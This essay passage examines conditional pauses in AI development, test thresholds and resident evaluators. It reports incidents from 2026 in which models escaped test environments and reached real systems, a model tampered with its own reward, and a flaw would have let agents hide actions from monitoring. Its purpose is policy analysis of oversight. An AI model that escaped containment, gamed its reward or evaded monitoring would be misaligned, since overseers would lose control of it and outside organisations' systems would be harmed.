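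In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for conditional pauses of this kind. The appeal of such pauses is their timing. *Pause For Thought* explains that the best time to pause would be just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers would then have the most advanced models to work with, but that nobody may know when that is.

The tests must be good before a halt begins, because their results determine when it should begin. Suppose research stops when a model solves at least eight of ten dangerous tasks. A model with an 80% chance of solving each one will reach eight only 68% of the time, so the rule will miss it about one time in three. Lowering the threshold to six would catch that model 97% of the time, but a weaker model, with a 60% chance on each task, would then trigger the halt 63% of the time instead of 17%. Using more tasks reduces both kinds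 of error, but it doesn't help if the tester's harness is so poor that the stronger model performs like the weaker one.

Ending the halt also depends on tests. Barnett doubted that anyone could prove an AI system safe, since it might hide its intentions even under close examination, so he expected people to extend a temporary moratorium by default. He cited Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which was supposed to last three months and became part of a plan to close every plant. Other moratoriums have ended quickly, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974. A halt with a fixed end date can run out before the tests are ready, while one that lasts until the tests are good enough may go on indefinitely.

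### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026, which gives a little practical evidence on this question. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet.

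To measure how well a model can hack, testers remove its usual safeguards and reward persistence, which makes the tests dangerous. A halt that starts with the riskiest activities may therefore stop these tests early, and it would be unfortunate if training then continued without them. Anthropic partly avoided this by also pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Work on test methods continued during the pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company built a program that detects attempts to escape from a test, blocks them and alerts a person. The company also gave outside testers new rules. Before a test, they should have the model try to break out under close supervision, and they should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it. They should also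 phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than say that there is no internet, which may be false. Internal and external cyber evaluations were running again by 31 August, so the pause lasted at most 39 days.

Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and tamper with its own reward, which the company's public models did not do to the same degree. Anthropic could already train a model capable enough for this experiment, so a ban on training stronger models would have allowed it, but a ban on all training would have prevented it.

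In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had not alerted it to misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits, to see whether a model will go outside them. Researchers could have built that exercise years earlier, but they saw the need for it only after capable models had misbehaved.

The clearest case of checks catching up came before the incidents. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Like benchmarks, these give a model a task and score the result. In April the company froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. The pause gave reviewers time to catch up, much as supporters of a halt would expect. Even so, some people later dismissed correct warnings about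 flawed environments.

OpenAI's pause in August resembled a halt to training stronger models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and meanwhile used smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research.

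In September OpenAI went further and halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. But it did not stop all testing. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how teams of AI agents tried to escape from the company's research environments. Only capable agents could have carried out this test. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

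Outsiders found problems too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in production, but the two organisations had not verified this.

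These pauses were all too short to test the argument about years of lost work. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 28% in 39 days and 7% in 11 days. The companies kept their staff, models and computers and chose what to stop, and most of the evidence comes from their own accounts. They also spent the time mainly on keeping models contained, which is a different problem from measuring what models can do. Still, the pauses show that people can keep improving tests while training, and even some testing, is stopped.

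### Slower development and resident evaluators

Many people in the industry now favour slowing development over stopping it. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, called for more coordination on the pace of development, and Anthropic reported that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed it. The company distinguishes pacing within one firm, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the industry, which needs rules that others can verify.

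Slowing down could help testers as much as stopping for a time. Suppose research continues, but the doubling time returns to seven months, the figure METR first measured. In the example of the team that needs 12 months to build its tasks, the models then go through 1.7 doublings while the team works, and the tasks stay useful for 16 months. That is slightly longer than after a one-year halt followed by progress at the current rate. Testers would also see the intermediate models. But a slowdown would require a lasting agreement among competitors, which may be as hard to get as a halt.

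Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that company leaders who called for pacing that month proposed resident evaluators, also known as embedded evaluators, as the first step. These are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei had gone further on enforcement in June. The Decoder reports that he wanted mandatory outside tests in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as the American aviation authority can with aircraft. This would allow a halt based on test results, but only for particular models, not for research.

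Resident evaluators could get access to capable models earlier than outsiders usually do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for a long time. The chance of an incident also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by prompting a finished model.

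Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that resident evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

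OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company to find out, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

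Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this access falls short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary, so either could narrow its own. A halt to training would be a good time for evaluators to examine existing models, but OpenAI's September pause shows that a company may stop evaluations too. Agreements with resident evaluators could settle in advance which models they may keep testing if training stops, and under what security measures.
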